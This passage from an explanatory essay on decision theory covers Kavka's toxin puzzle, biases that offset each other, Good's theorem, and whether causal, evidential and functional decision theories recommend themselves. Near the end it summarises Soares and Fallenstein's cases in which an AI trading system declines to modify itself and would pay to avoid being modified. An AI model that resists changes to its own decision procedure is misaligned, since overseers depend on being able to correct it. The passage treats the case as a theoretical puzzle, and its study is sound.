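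The billionaire's terms forbid the kind of extra options that helped the savers and the smokers, which would solve the problem at once. You can't hire a hitman to kill you if you don't drink the toxin, or sign a contract that would in that case give everything you own to your least favourite political party. You also can't use hypnosis or deliberately forget the facts. Kavka concluded that we can't intend whatever we like, because our reasons for acting limit our intentions, just as evidence limits our beliefs.

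Gauthier thought a rational person could win the million. The philosopher MacIntosh (2022) sets out the conditions in Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*. It is rational to intend an act only if you can expect that doing it will be rational, and it is never rational to carry out an intention if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never had it. Say the million is worth 100 to you and the illness −5:

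intend to drink, and drink = 100 − 5 = 95

never intend to drink = 0

Drinking the toxin passes Gauthier's test, because 95 is better than 0. Keeping the money and pouring the toxin away would be worth 100, but a person who deliberates this way can't form the intention to drink. The same test rules out some threats. Suppose Ruth threatens to resign from a job she likes unless she gets a rise, and her employer refuses. Resigning would leave her worse off than if she had never made the threat, so she shouldn't resign, and she can't rationally intend to beforehand.

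Levy argues in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that this fails because a good reason for an intention doesn't make the intended act rational. Also, if you can still reconsider in the afternoon, you have every reason to pour the toxin away, and you knew that at midnight. If you can't reconsider, you are bound much as Odysseus was by his ropes, and drinking is no longer a choice.

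Sticking to a plan looks more sensible in other cases. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a device that delivers an electric current. Each week he can turn the current up by one of a thousand steps, each too small to feel, and collect $10,000, but he can never permanently turn it down. Every step seems worth taking, yet the last ones leave him in agony. Nearly everyone thinks he should stop early, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but far fewer think it rational to drink the toxin.

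Michael Bratman, another philosopher of planning, has a test that explains the difference. He thinks a rational planner should generally keep to a plan if they would later regret abandoning it. The man with the device would regret going on, and someone who spends their retirement savings would regret that. But a person who pours away the toxin with a million dollars already in the bank would not regret it. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that the man needs a plan. They argue that he only has to stop in good time, just as someone browsing the web can get back to an urgent memo without deciding in advance exactly when.

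Bratman's test gives more believable advice than Gauthier's, but a person who follows it doesn't win the million. Whether anyone can win it depends on what they are like at midnight. Someone who knows they will choose by expected utility in the afternoon can't intend to drink. A superstitious person who fears that taking the money and not drinking would bring bad luck might find it easy. So might people, whom Kavka calls strange, who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. They would promise themselves to drink, collect the money, then drink and be ill that afternoon. Anyone else would have to acquire that pride by midnight and keep it the next day, when keeping it would earn them no more money.

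## Why correcting one part of a decision procedure can worsen its results

The superstitious person in Kavka's puzzle wins a million dollars only because of a false belief. Errors can also be useful in ordinary decisions if one offsets another, which is the main argument of *Evolved Bayesians will be biased*. In taw's creatures, natural selection acted only on the choices that their procedures for estimating (A) and deciding (D) produced together, so neither procedure had to be accurate alone.

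taw gives examples of two kinds of offsetting. An agent might overestimate how dangerous snakes are and also overestimate his skill at dodging them, and so end up exactly as afraid of snakes as he should be. Both of those errors are in A. Or he might overestimate his chance of influencing the tribe's policy, but also demand unreasonably good odds before he tries. In that case an error in A offsets an error in D. If he learns his true chances and still demands the same odds, he will keep quiet when he ought to speak.

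### Crossing a field

Suppose crossing a field is worth 10 to a walker and a snakebite costs her 1,000. If *p* is the chance of a bite:

EU(cross) = 10 − 1,000*p*

Staying out is worth 0, so she should cross only when the risk is below 1 per cent. She estimates every risk at three times its true value, but crosses whenever her estimate is below 3 per cent. The table shows what she does at three fields and what each choice is worth to her on average.

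| | True risk 0.5% | True risk 2% | True risk 4% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors | Crosses, +5 | Stays out, 0 | Stays out, 0 | 5 |
| Estimates corrected | Crosses, +5 | Crosses, −10 | Stays out, 0 | −5 |
| Threshold corrected | Stays out, 0 | Stays out, 0 | Stays out, 0 | 0 |
| Both corrected | Crosses, +5 | Stays out, 0 | Stays out, 0 | 5 |

With both errors, she chooses perfectly. If a course corrects only her estimates, she sees that the second field's risk is 2 per cent, which is below her threshold, so she crosses at an expected loss of 10. If the course corrects only her threshold, she turns down a crossing worth making.

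A smaller correction does much less harm. If she learns to double risks instead of tripling them, she crosses at true risks up to 1.5 per cent, half a point too high. With fully accurate estimates, her limit is two points too high. If the fields' risks are evenly spread, the smaller correction leads her to cross a quarter as many bad fields and lose, on average, a quarter as much on each, so the total harm is one-sixteenth as large.

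All this assumes that her 3 per cent threshold is a mistake. If she loses only 333 from a bite, then 3 per cent is the right threshold for her, and the tripled estimates have been keeping her out of fields she should have crossed. Correcting them would then only help. In a similar case, taw thought D was wrong if it treated death by shark as worse than an equally painful death by infection, and a commenter replied that preferring one death to another is not inconsistent.

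We can't tell by watching whether a walker who stays out of every field with a risk above 1 per cent has accurate estimates and a sound threshold, or two errors that cancel out. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) uses a mathematical model to show that infinitely many combinations of beliefs about risks and consequences can produce the same tendency to avoid a serious mistake.

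McKay and Efferson also question whether evolution would produce false beliefs. If being bitten is far worse than missing a crossing, selection favours people who cross only at low risks, but they can do that with accurate estimates. False estimates would be an advantage only if something ruled out accurate ones, for example if the brain circuits needed for them used too many resources. *Systematic Errors and the Theory of Natural Selection* (Waldman, 1994) offers another explanation, showing that in a species that reproduces sexually, selection can stabilise traits that aren't the best possible. A child who inherits accurate estimates from one parent and a lax threshold from the other may do worse than either parent, so a better trait needn't spread. These are reasons to think that offsetting errors could evolve, but not evidence that any particular human errors offset each other.

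### The second best

Economists had a general version of this argument long before taw. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the theory of the second best, which showed that when one condition for an ideal outcome can't be met, meeting as many of the others as possible isn't necessarily an improvement. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, gives the example of someone who starts baking a chocolate cake and finds there is no chocolate. Buying a cake or choosing another recipe would be better than following the rest of this one.

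Lancaster's example was an economy with a competitive sector, a monopoly that nobody can change, and a monopoly whose price the government regulates. In an ideal economy, the regulated firm would charge what it costs to produce one more unit. But when the other monopoly overcharges, the regulated firm should generally charge more than that cost too.

Besharov (2004), in *Second‐Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, applied the theory of the second best to individuals. He asked whether you should teach a friend who constantly overestimates his abilities to be less optimistic. In the model, a person decides how much effort to make today for a later benefit. The person overestimates what effort achieves, is present-biased, and feels regret about how much effort they made.

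A simpler case shows how the first two of these can cancel. Suppose a project costs 10 in effort today and will bring a benefit of 12 next month, so it is worth doing. Your friend expects a benefit of 15, but gives later benefits only 0.7 of their proper weight:

with both biases: 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, which is more than 10, so he does the project

with overconfidence corrected: 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, which is less than 10, so he doesn't

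Besharov cites a similar example about pensions, in which people who are inclined to save too little also overestimate how much they will need in retirement. He points out that correcting every known bias may still do harm, because there may be unknown ones. When correction takes effort, a fully informed person might sensibly leave some biases alone.

taw went further, and concluded that improving A or D alone will lead to much worse decisions. This is plausible only because taw assumed that the creatures' choices were perfect to begin with, so that no change could improve them. If evolution left people with choices that were merely good enough to survive on, all that follows is Lipsey and Lancaster's weaker conclusion that a partial correction might help or harm.

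The weaker conclusion is easy to abuse, because anyone who dislikes a reform can imagine a hidden error that it would expose. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, a critique of how economists use the idea, compares this to "filling imaginary economic boxes". An objection to correcting your friend's overconfidence is worth taking seriously only if the objector names the other bias and gives a reason to think your friend has it.

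### Bold forecasts and timid choices

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes two errors that can offset each other, and argues that both come from treating each decision as unique. People are too cautious because they don't consider that the gains and losses from many separate risks tend to even out. They are also too optimistic because they base forecasts on their own plans instead of on how similar plans have turned out.

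Suppose a manager can approve a project that will either gain $1.1 million or lose $1 million, with equal chances. On average it gains $50,000, which a large firm should accept. The manager counts losses double, but also adds 20 percentage points to every chance of success. In millions of dollars, the project looks like this:

with both errors: 0.7 × 1.1 − 2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.17, so the manager approves

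with the forecast corrected: 0.5 × 1.1 − 2 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.45, so the manager refuses

Correcting only the timidity can make decisions worse. Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, advise managers to stop worrying about risk when the stakes aren't huge and do whatever is best on average. This is good advice for a manager with accurate forecasts. But suppose another project would gain $1.1 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed, and the manager thinks its chance of success is 60 per cent when it is only 40. A timid manager with this forecast rejects the project. One who takes the advice but keeps the forecast values it at 0.6 × 1.1 − 0.4 × 1 = $0.26 million and approves it, although it would lose $0.16 million on average.

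It is hard to know how often bold forecasts offset people's timidity in real firms. An article in Scientific American points out that optimism seems so successful at overcoming the fear of loss partly because biographers write about the few entrepreneurs who succeed spectacularly rather than the many who fail.

### Good's theorem

Learning the truth made the walker worse off. This seems to contradict a theorem the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal agent. According to Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of it in unpublished notes in the 1920s.

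The agent can choose an act now, or first make an observation and then choose. Writing Σ for a sum over the possible results of the observation, and max for the value of the best available act:

EU(choose now) = max Σ P(result) × EU(act, given result)

EU(look first) = Σ P(result) × max EU(act, given result)

An agent who looks first can pick the best act for each result, while an agent who chooses now must pick one act to cover every result. Whatever the result is, the best act for it is at least as good as that single act, so looking first is at least as good on average.

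Suppose a walker who makes no errors faces a field whose risk is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2 per cent. If she can't find out which, crossing is worth 10 − 12.5 = −2.5 on average, so she stays out and gets 0. If she can find out, she crosses when the risk is 0.5 per cent, which is worth 5, and stays out when it is 2 per cent, so she gets 2.5 on average.

The walker with two errors also averages 2.5 if she can look at the field, because her errors cancel. When someone tells her, truthfully and for free, that she has been tripling risks, she starts to cross both kinds of field, and her average falls by 5, to (5 − 10) ÷ 2 = −2.5 per field.

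The walker's case doesn't contradict the theorem, because she isn't an ideal agent. Skyrms points out that the proof assumes the agent is certain that she will revise her credences properly and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. The walker revises her credences properly but doesn't then choose the best act. Skyrms's example is a compulsive loser, who learns correctly from the evidence and then picks the worst act. Someone who knew that her threshold was wrong and couldn't change it would have good reason to decline the lesson about her estimates.

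Real people can violate the same assumption without having a faulty threshold. Besharov mentions the "curse of knowledge", in which people predicting what others will do can't ignore their own knowledge, so they may predict better with less information.

Good's theorem has other premises that can fail, even for an ideal agent. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a choice between a crime novel and a biography when you could first find out who the villain is. Knowing would spoil the novel, so you sensibly prefer not to find out. Another case is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may peek into the opaque box, and the predictor has taken this into account. A follower of EDT who peeks will take both boxes whatever she sees, and taking both is strong evidence that the million isn't there, so she prefers not to peek.

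Ahmed and Salow describe a subtler failure in *Don't Look Now*. An unmarked clock has one hand with 60 possible positions, and a glance tells you where the hand is only to within one position either way. For 60 cents you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. If you don't look, each bet is worth 50 cents to you, so you refuse both. If you look when the hand is at 53, you can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so you bet on even and lose. You would lose in the same way wherever the hand was. The example is controversial because it requires that you can't tell exactly what you have learned from the glance. If you could, you would work out that the hand was at 53.

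### When both parts can change

The walker's trouble depends on her threshold staying where it is, and several people replied to taw that it may not. If A and D are as entangled as one commenter thought, a person who learns that snakes are less dangerous may become more or less careful without deliberately changing D. Others pointed out that psychologists have studied errors of choice as well as errors of estimation, and that people can work on both at once.

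An experiment that Rabin and Bazerman describe supports this. Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to make two choices on the same sheet. In the first, 84 per cent preferred a sure $240 to a 25 per cent chance of $1,000. In the second, 87 per cent preferred a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750.

| | 75% of the time | 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The two popular choices together | Lose $760 | Gain $240 |
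| The two unpopular choices together | Lose $750 | Gain $250 |

The popular pair is $10 worse whatever happens. When Rabin and a colleague later repeated the experiment with smaller stakes and showed people the combined results, nobody chose the worse pair. The people who had chosen it needed to consider the two choices together, which is a change in how they decide. They didn't need better estimates, because the sheet gave them the probabilities.

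Another reply was that errors that cancelled in the ancestral environment often don't cancel now. Suppose the walker moves to a country where the dangerous snakes are small and dull, so she notices only a third of the risk. She judges a field with a true risk of 6 per cent to be 2 per cent, and crosses at an expected loss of 50. Correcting her estimates would keep her out of that field. She would still cross some fields she shouldn't, but none with a true risk above 3 per cent.

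Better estimates seem to have helped both the Go players who studied with superhuman programs and the business students who had trained against bias. No hidden fault in D spoiled the result in either case.

The clearest test of a single correction comes from the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler, whose work Rabin and Bazerman also report. They offered students a package of 150 small gambles with real money at stake. The package would earn $6 on average and had only a 1 in 300 chance of losing anything, but the students put that chance at about 1 in 4, and only 49 per cent accepted. When the researchers showed them a picture of the possible results, 90 per cent accepted. Correcting the students' overestimate of the risk helped because it had been adding to any timidity they had, rather than offsetting rashness.

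Most examples of harmful correction are models or thought experiments. As one commenter complained, taw offered no data. taw's claim that A and D are probably both "ridiculously wrong" also seems too strong. Another commenter pointed out that the eye and brain turn light into an accurate picture of the world, with optical illusions as rare exceptions. In such cases, A seems to work well without help from errors in D.

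### Starting where one is losing

One commenter who replied to taw advised people to focus on areas where they consistently lose, because they can't be upsetting a finely tuned balance there. This advice is sensible within limits. If the walker is bitten so often that the harm outweighs the benefit of her crossings, her errors plainly aren't cancelling out.

But the errors may still partly cancel. Suppose she triples every risk and crosses whenever her estimate is below 6 per cent. She then crosses at true risks up to 2 per cent, and loses on average on every field with a risk between 1 and 2 per cent. By the commenter's rule, this is a good place to start making corrections. But if she corrects her estimates first, she will cross at true risks up to 6 per cent, and on a field with a 5 per cent risk she will lose 40 on average. She would do better to lower her threshold, or to change both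 together.

So she needs to know whether she crosses too often or too rarely, as well as that she is losing. She crosses too often, and any correction that makes snakes seem less dangerous will make her cross more. The students in the gambling experiment were refusing too often, and the picture made them refuse less. This check requires only a reasonable idea of what the better choices would have been, not a full list of one's biases.

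Losses can be hard to spot, however. A walker who crosses 20 fields, each with a 2 per cent risk of a bite, has about a two in three chance of never being bitten. She will probably think she is winning, and if she followed the commenter's advice, she would leave her procedure alone. Someone who stays out of every field never finds out which ones she could have crossed safely.

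## When a decision theory recommends adopting a different one

The walker was worse off for learning the truth about snakes because she couldn't also repair her threshold. Decision theorists have studied an agent who, unlike the walker, makes no errors and can adopt any decision theory she likes. If she uses her current theory to choose one, it may recommend a different theory.

Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a method for a series of decisions is itself a decision, so a decision theory that is general enough should apply to it. Building on this, Meacham calls a theory self-recommending, from a person's point of view, if the choices it would lead her to make are among the best by the theory's own standard.

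A good theory can fail this test because of the person using it. Someone may know that a coin landed heads but expect to forget this before she can bet on it. She would do better with a rule of always betting on heads than with a theory that relies on her memory. Someone who cares about other people's happiness but expects to care only about money later would prefer a rule that keeps promoting happiness. A theory may also recommend that the alcoholic stay at home because he expects to drink at the bar. Yet it may rank a rule of going there and not drinking above its own advice, because it assesses the rule as if he would follow it. Meacham therefore applies the test only to people who revise their credences properly, keep the same values and are almost certain that they will do what the theory prescribes.

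### Judging a theory by its own standard

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, uses the test to eliminate theories. He treats a decision theory as a means to a person's ends, so it should be judged by how well it serves those ends. But every theory does well in some situations and badly in others, and weighing the good results against the bad is what a decision theory is for. He concludes that the fair way to judge a theory is by its own standard.

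He thinks this is fairer than a money pump, which shows only that a theory does badly in one series of choices. In *Lecture 4*, Pettigrew (2025) gives the example of a tennis player with an even chance of winning her match. One gamble gains 2 if she wins and loses 1 if she doesn't, and a second loses 1 if she wins and gains 2 if she doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains 1 for certain, but a very cautious person refuses each of them. Now suppose she thinks the second gamble is as likely to repeat the first as to reverse it. Taking both would then risk a loss of 2. By her own cautious standard, refusing everything is the best plan across the two possibilities, so she can regard the missed gain as acceptable.

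Expected utility theory passes the test. Suppose a person knows that she will face one of several decision problems, but not which, and must pick a theory to choose for her:

value of a theory = Σ P(problem) × EU(option the theory picks in that problem)

Expected utility theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility in every problem, so no rival theory can have a higher total expected utility across them.

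The proof assumes that adopting a theory doesn't change which problems the person will face, and that the state of the world doesn't depend on the option she chooses. Causal and evidential decision theory exist largely to handle cases where the second assumption fails. Pettigrew leaves open whether these two theories recommend themselves.

Passing this test is little evidence that a theory is good, because a theory that permits every option also permits adopting itself. The worst-case rule Ruth followed when she took the train does too, if she might face a problem in which every option could lead to the worst possible outcome. Every theory then has the same worst case, so the rule gives her no reason to switch.

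### Caution about risk

Many people are more cautious than expected utility theory allows, and some philosophers think they are entitled to be. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, an option's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus each successive increase in utility multiplied by R(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. The function R represents the person's attitude to risk. If R(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If R(*p*) = *p*², the person is cautious, because squaring a probability between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so possible improvements count for less.

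Suppose she can have 1 for sure, or toss a coin for 3 or nothing. The sure thing is worth 1 on either theory, and the toss is worth:

expected utility = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

risk-weighted expected utility = 0 + R(0.5) × 3 = 0.25 × 3 = 0.75

Expected utility theory recommends the toss and the risk-weighted theory recommends the sure thing, but so far the difference is only in how much risk to accept.

A problem arises when she has to decide in advance. Suppose an earlier coin toss determines whether she faces this choice. If it lands heads, she gets 3. If it lands tails, her broker must choose for her between the sure 1 and the second toss, and she has to leave instructions now.

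instruct the broker to take the 1: 1 + R(0.5) × (3 − 1) = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5

instruct the broker to toss: 0 + R(0.75) × 3 = 0.5625 × 3 = 1.69

She should tell the broker to toss, although she would take the 1 if she were standing there herself. Her values and her view of the coins are the same in both cases. The conflict arises because squaring gives more weight to raising a probability that is already high. The toss on its own raises her chance of getting 3 from zero to a half, which adds 0.25 to the weight. The toss as part of the plan raises that chance from a half to three-quarters, which adds 0.31.

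The example uses one particular R, but *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) shows that the conflict is much more general. The paper uses a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, in which the prize depends on which of 100 lottery tickets is drawn.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| 1B | £0 | £5m | £1m |
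| 2A | £1m | £1m | £0 |
| 2B | £0 | £5m | £0 |

Many people prefer 1A to 1B because 1A guarantees a million, and prefer 2B to 2A because both are long shots and 2B has a much bigger prize. Expected utility theory rules out this combination of preferences, since the two choices differ only in the last column, where the options in each pair are identical. Risk-weighted theories are designed to permit it.

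Tickets 1 to 11 on their own offer a choice between a certain £1m and a 10 in 11 chance of £5m. Suppose a person has an 11 per cent chance of facing that choice and must leave instructions with her broker in advance. If she will otherwise get £1m, she is in effect choosing between 1A and 1B, so she tells the broker to take the certain £1m. If she will otherwise get nothing, she is in effect choosing between 2A and 2B, so she tells the broker to take the risk. Whichever option she would pick if she faced the smaller choice herself, she leaves the opposite instruction in one of these two cases. Someone exactly indifferent between the two options in the smaller choice avoids this conflict, but adding a small bonus to one of them brings it back.

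These theories don't necessarily recommend expected utility theory instead. Pettigrew calculated which R a person does best to adopt, by her own standard, when she may face any choice between two options with two possible outcomes each. If she starts with R(*p*) = *p*², she does best to adopt a somewhat less cautious R, with an exponent between about 1.2 and 2, but not expected utility theory, where the exponent is 1. People who seek risk, with exponents of 0.5 or 0.7, would switch to expected utility theory. For some other distributions of problems, the person with an exponent of 2 would prefer 2.1, which is more cautious.

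Theories for people with imprecise credences have a milder version of the problem. Suppose someone can say only that the tennis player's chance of winning is between 20 and 80 per cent. One popular rule, E-Admissibility, lets her choose any option that is best on at least one credence in that range. She may refuse the first gamble, which is worth −0.4 at 20 per cent, and she may refuse the second, which is worth −0.4 at 80 per cent. But suppose she is equally likely to be offered either one. If *p* is the chance that the player wins:

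accept whichever gamble comes = ½ × (3*p* − 1) + ½ × (2 − 3*p*) = 0.5

refuse whichever gamble comes = 0

Accepting both is better than refusing both on every credence in her range, so the rule forbids a plan to refuse both even though it permits each refusal on its own. Pettigrew and colleagues conclude that she has to coordinate her choices by picking one credence from the range and using it for every choice. It is then hard to see how she differs from someone who had a precise credence all along.

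### Defences of cautious theories

Defenders of risk-weighted theories could reply that they meant their theories for ordinary choices, not for choices between strategies. This reply is difficult to maintain, because the instructions to the broker have the same prizes and probabilities as an ordinary lottery, and the theories were supposed to depend only on prizes and probabilities.

A more radical defence is to let the person's credences change when she learns which problem she faces, even if learning this gives her no evidence about how the gamble will turn out. With the right change, her choice on the spot would match her earlier instructions. Pettigrew and colleagues admit that this is possible but consider it a serious drawback, and it does seem odd to revise one's opinion of a coin because somebody has offered a bet on it.

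Their own argument also has a weakness, because they chose the 11 per cent chance to produce the conflict, and few people are ever in that position. The reply is that the conflict reveals an inconsistency even if nobody exploits it. They also tested the theory on much wider sets of possible problems, with nine credences, fifteen exponents and 25 ways of distributing the utilities. In every case, someone using the theory would have preferred a slightly different R. But they have no general proof, and in all of these tests R was a power of *p*.

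The simplest way to remove the conflict is resolute choice, in which the agent does what she would have told the broker to do. But she then has to give up the theory's verdict on the choice she now faces.

### Changing before or after the prediction

Pettigrew's proof doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, where the money in the opaque box depends on what a predictor expects the agent to do. Suppose a follower of CDT learns on Monday that a predictor who is right 99 times in 100 will study her on Tuesday. She can take a pill that will make her a one-boxer. The pill would affect what the predictor finds, so she counts the prediction among its effects:

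EU(take the pill) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

EU(remain a two-boxer) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She should pay up to $979,000 for the pill. The two figures behind this amount measure what the pill would cause. EDT gives the same figures for the choice between the boxes, but uses them to measure what each act is evidence of.

Now suppose that the predictor studied her on Sunday. Nothing she swallows on Monday can alter the contents of the box. If *q* is the probability that the million is there:

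EU(take the pill) = *q* × $1,000,000

EU(remain a two-boxer) = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

This time she should refuse the pill even if it is free.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a paper on how an advanced AI system should make decisions, describes the same reversal in a prisoner's dilemma. A program will play against an exact copy of itself, with the same payoffs as in the American students' game. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the program turn itself into a cooperator, because the copy will then cooperate too and the program will get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, CDT treats the other program's choice as independent. If the copy has a probability *p* of cooperating, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so each program leaves itself as it is and defects.

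### The rule that CDT would adopt

Suppose the agent uses CDT on Monday to decide how she will act in every later problem. She will treat everything her decision can influence as depending on the rule she chooses, including Tuesday's prediction and any copy someone makes of her on Wednesday. She will treat everything else as fixed. Her best rule is therefore to do, in each later problem, whatever it would have been best to commit to on Monday.

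| | Predictor studied her before Monday | Predictor studies her after Monday |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps CDT | Takes both boxes, averages $11,000 | Takes both boxes, averages $11,000 |
| She adopts the new rule on Monday | Takes both boxes, averages $11,000 | Takes one box, averages $990,000 |

She won't want to change again on Wednesday, because under the new rule she still evaluates everything from Monday's standpoint. An otherwise identical agent who first got the chance to change on Wednesday would adopt a rule with a different dividing line. Two agents with the same values could act differently for the rest of their lives because one of them got the chance two days earlier.

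Whether Monday's decision can influence a prediction matters, not simply when the prediction is made. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail case, a researcher has copied the original program of a wealthy AI trading system. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each, unless the system pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident of being paid. Before he decides, the system can modify itself so that it would never pay.

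If the system would take this chance to modify itself, the researcher could predict that from the old program and would not release the virus. But a system that follows CDT reasons that changing itself now can't alter a program he copied earlier. If the virus is coming anyway, refusing to pay would only raise the system's loss from $100 million to $150 million. So it declines the modification, and in some versions of the story it would pay up to $49 million to avoid being modified. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

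Meacham describes a case in which the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born. None of her decisions can come early enough to influence the forecast, so if she follows CDT, she takes both boxes even if she can bind herself to a choice in advance.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that programmers can't give a machine CDT and rely on the machine to fix its own decision theory. They prefer updateless decision theory, under which an agent picks the best overall policy and follows it whatever she then observes. She also treats her choice as determining what her decision procedure does everywhere it runs, including in a predictor's model of her. Functional decision theory, a later, related theory, shares this second idea. An agent who reasons this way cooperates with her copy and refuses the blackmailer. But this reasoning requires an account of what would be true if a procedure gave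 a different result than it actually does, and in 2014 nobody had a satisfactory one.

### Two transparent boxes

EDT can also fail to recommend itself. Meacham uses a version of Newcomb's problem, from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which both boxes are transparent. A follower of EDT can see whether the million is there, so her choice is no longer evidence about it. She takes both boxes either way, since $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000 and $1,000 is better than nothing.

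The predictor expects this and usually leaves out the million. If the predictor is again 99 per cent accurate, she averages $11,000, while someone who takes only the first box, whatever is in it, averages $990,000. Before she looks, EDT therefore ranks that person's rule far above its own. In the rare cases when the predictor is wrong, that rule requires her to take an empty box and leave $1,000 in plain sight.

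CDT stops recommending a change once the agent can no longer influence the prediction, but EDT can recommend one until she learns what is in the boxes. If the predictor studied her yesterday and she hasn't looked in the boxes yet, a follower of EDT would still take the pill, because becoming a one-boxer would be evidence that the boxes contain more money.

Soares and Fallenstein have a case in which the cost of EDT is easier to see. An AI trading system has a 0.4 per cent chance of losing $150 million in a scandal. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict what the system will do, sends it a demand for $100 million in two circumstances. One is that there is no scandal and the system would pay. The other is that there is a scandal and it wouldn't. The message explains all this. For a system that has received it, paying is proof that there is no scandal and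 refusing is proof that there is, so EDT recommends paying. In millions of dollars, the expected losses of the two policies are:

policy of paying = 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

policy of refusing = 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

A system that uses EDT to choose a policy before any message arrives will choose to refuse.

CDT can undermine itself even when no predictor is involved. It would recommend that Eve adopt a rule that stops her after a hundred pieces of Satan's apple, but once she had taken the hundredth, it would recommend taking another. Meacham points out that if Eve could bind herself at the start, CDT would recommend itself, since binding would be one of the acts it prescribes. Likewise, EDT would recommend itself to a follower who could bind herself before seeing the boxes.

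### Whether a true theory can advise against itself

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that a decision theory can recommend adopting a different one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily very irrational, so threats no longer affect him and the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. By the same reasoning, a theory can imply that people should stop using it, or even stop believing it, and still be true. Philosophers call such a theory self-effacing.

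Parfit also discussed theories that defeat their own aims. Fullhart (2023) explains in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* that a theory is indirectly self-defeating if people achieve its aims less well by trying to follow it. For instance, someone who always aims at her own good will miss out on real friendship. A theory is directly self-defeating if people achieve its aims less well even when they follow it successfully.

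Fullhart defends theories of the second kind too. One of his examples is a left-wing Russian nobleman of 20 who knows that he will be right-wing by 60. At 20 he signs away $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at 60 he gives $50,000 to right-wing ones. The gifts cancel out, and at both ages he would prefer making neither to making both. But each gift is the best way to satisfy his preferences at the time. Fullhart argues that a theory which recommends both gifts can still be consistent and guide action, so self-defeat alone is no reason to reject it.

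Pettigrew argues the opposite, that a self-undermining theory can't be correct. If it were, using it would be irrational, because the theory implies that it is. But it can't be irrational to choose in line with the correct account of rationality. He grants that the correct theory might be too laborious for people to use, but his argument concerns theories that recommend against their own use even when applying them takes no time or effort and never goes wrong.

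Parfit's robber case directly challenges the claim that using the correct theory can't be irrational. Pettigrew and colleagues now make an exception for such cases, which brings the two positions closer. They accept that a causal decision theorist should pay for a pill that turns her into a one-boxer before the prediction, but they don't count this against CDT, because the pill gives her a better problem to face. The drug does the same for the man with the safe. They object to theories that undermine themselves when a change of strategy affects only which options the person picks. That description fits the cautious investor and her broker but not the nobleman, whose preferences change.

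Without some exception of this kind, the test would probably eliminate every theory. A rich eccentric could offer a million dollars to anyone who gives up a particular theory, and almost any theory based on results would recommend accepting. Pettigrew himself raises the worry that every theory for cases like Newcomb's problem may be self-undermining.

Defenders of functional decision theory reject the exception for CDT. They point out that Newcomb's predictor, unlike the eccentric, responds only to which boxes a person will take, not to which theory she uses. They argue that failing in such a problem is a fault in the theory.

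In an online debate on this point, one participant sympathetic to CDT replied by distinguishing CDT as a criterion from CDT as a procedure. If an act is rational only when it has the best expected effects, then it can be irrational to build a machine that always looks for such acts, or to choose to be like that oneself, because the procedure has effects of its own. Utilitarians take a similar position when they say that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, but advise against calculating happiness all day.

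One critic replied that this leaves CDT with little to recommend it. Much of CDT's appeal comes from the principle that a rational person never does something that will definitely make things worse. Taking one box definitely forfeits $1,000, yet the rule that CDT recommends adopting on Monday requires it whenever the predictor studies the agent after that. If people are going to break the principle anyway, the critic said, they may as well use a simpler theory that earns more.

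The defender answered that it can be rational to become someone who will do what definitely makes things worse, even though doing it is irrational. The claim that functional decision theory earns more also depends on how the value of adopting a rule is measured. If the value depends only on what adopting the rule causes, then by definition no rule beats the one that causal decision theory would adopt. Functional decision theory comes out ahead only if the value also includes predictions that the adoption couldn't have caused, and whether to include them is the point in dispute.

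Both sides appealed to a case in which a transparent box contains a million dollars if a predictor expected you to open it, and a bomb if not. The predictor errs once in a trillion times, and you can see the bomb. Functional decision theory recommends opening the box, because people who would open it even then almost always find the million. The defender of CDT thought it plainly irrational to blow yourself up for the sake of a policy. The critics replied that a one in a trillion chance of disaster is a risk worth taking for near-certain wealth.

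*How to not do decision theory backwards*, a LessWrong post, suggests that neither reaction should settle the matter. An intuition that you should leave the box shut amounts to a belief that you have decisive reasons to do so, and any justification has to come from those reasons. CDT's defenders can cite the certain death that opening the box would cause, while the other side can cite the million that people with a policy of opening it nearly always get. Everyone in the debate could agree that this payoff matters when choosing a procedure. They disagreed about whether it still matters once you can see the bomb, and CDT's recommendation of other procedures doesn't answer that.

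### What a person can do with the advice

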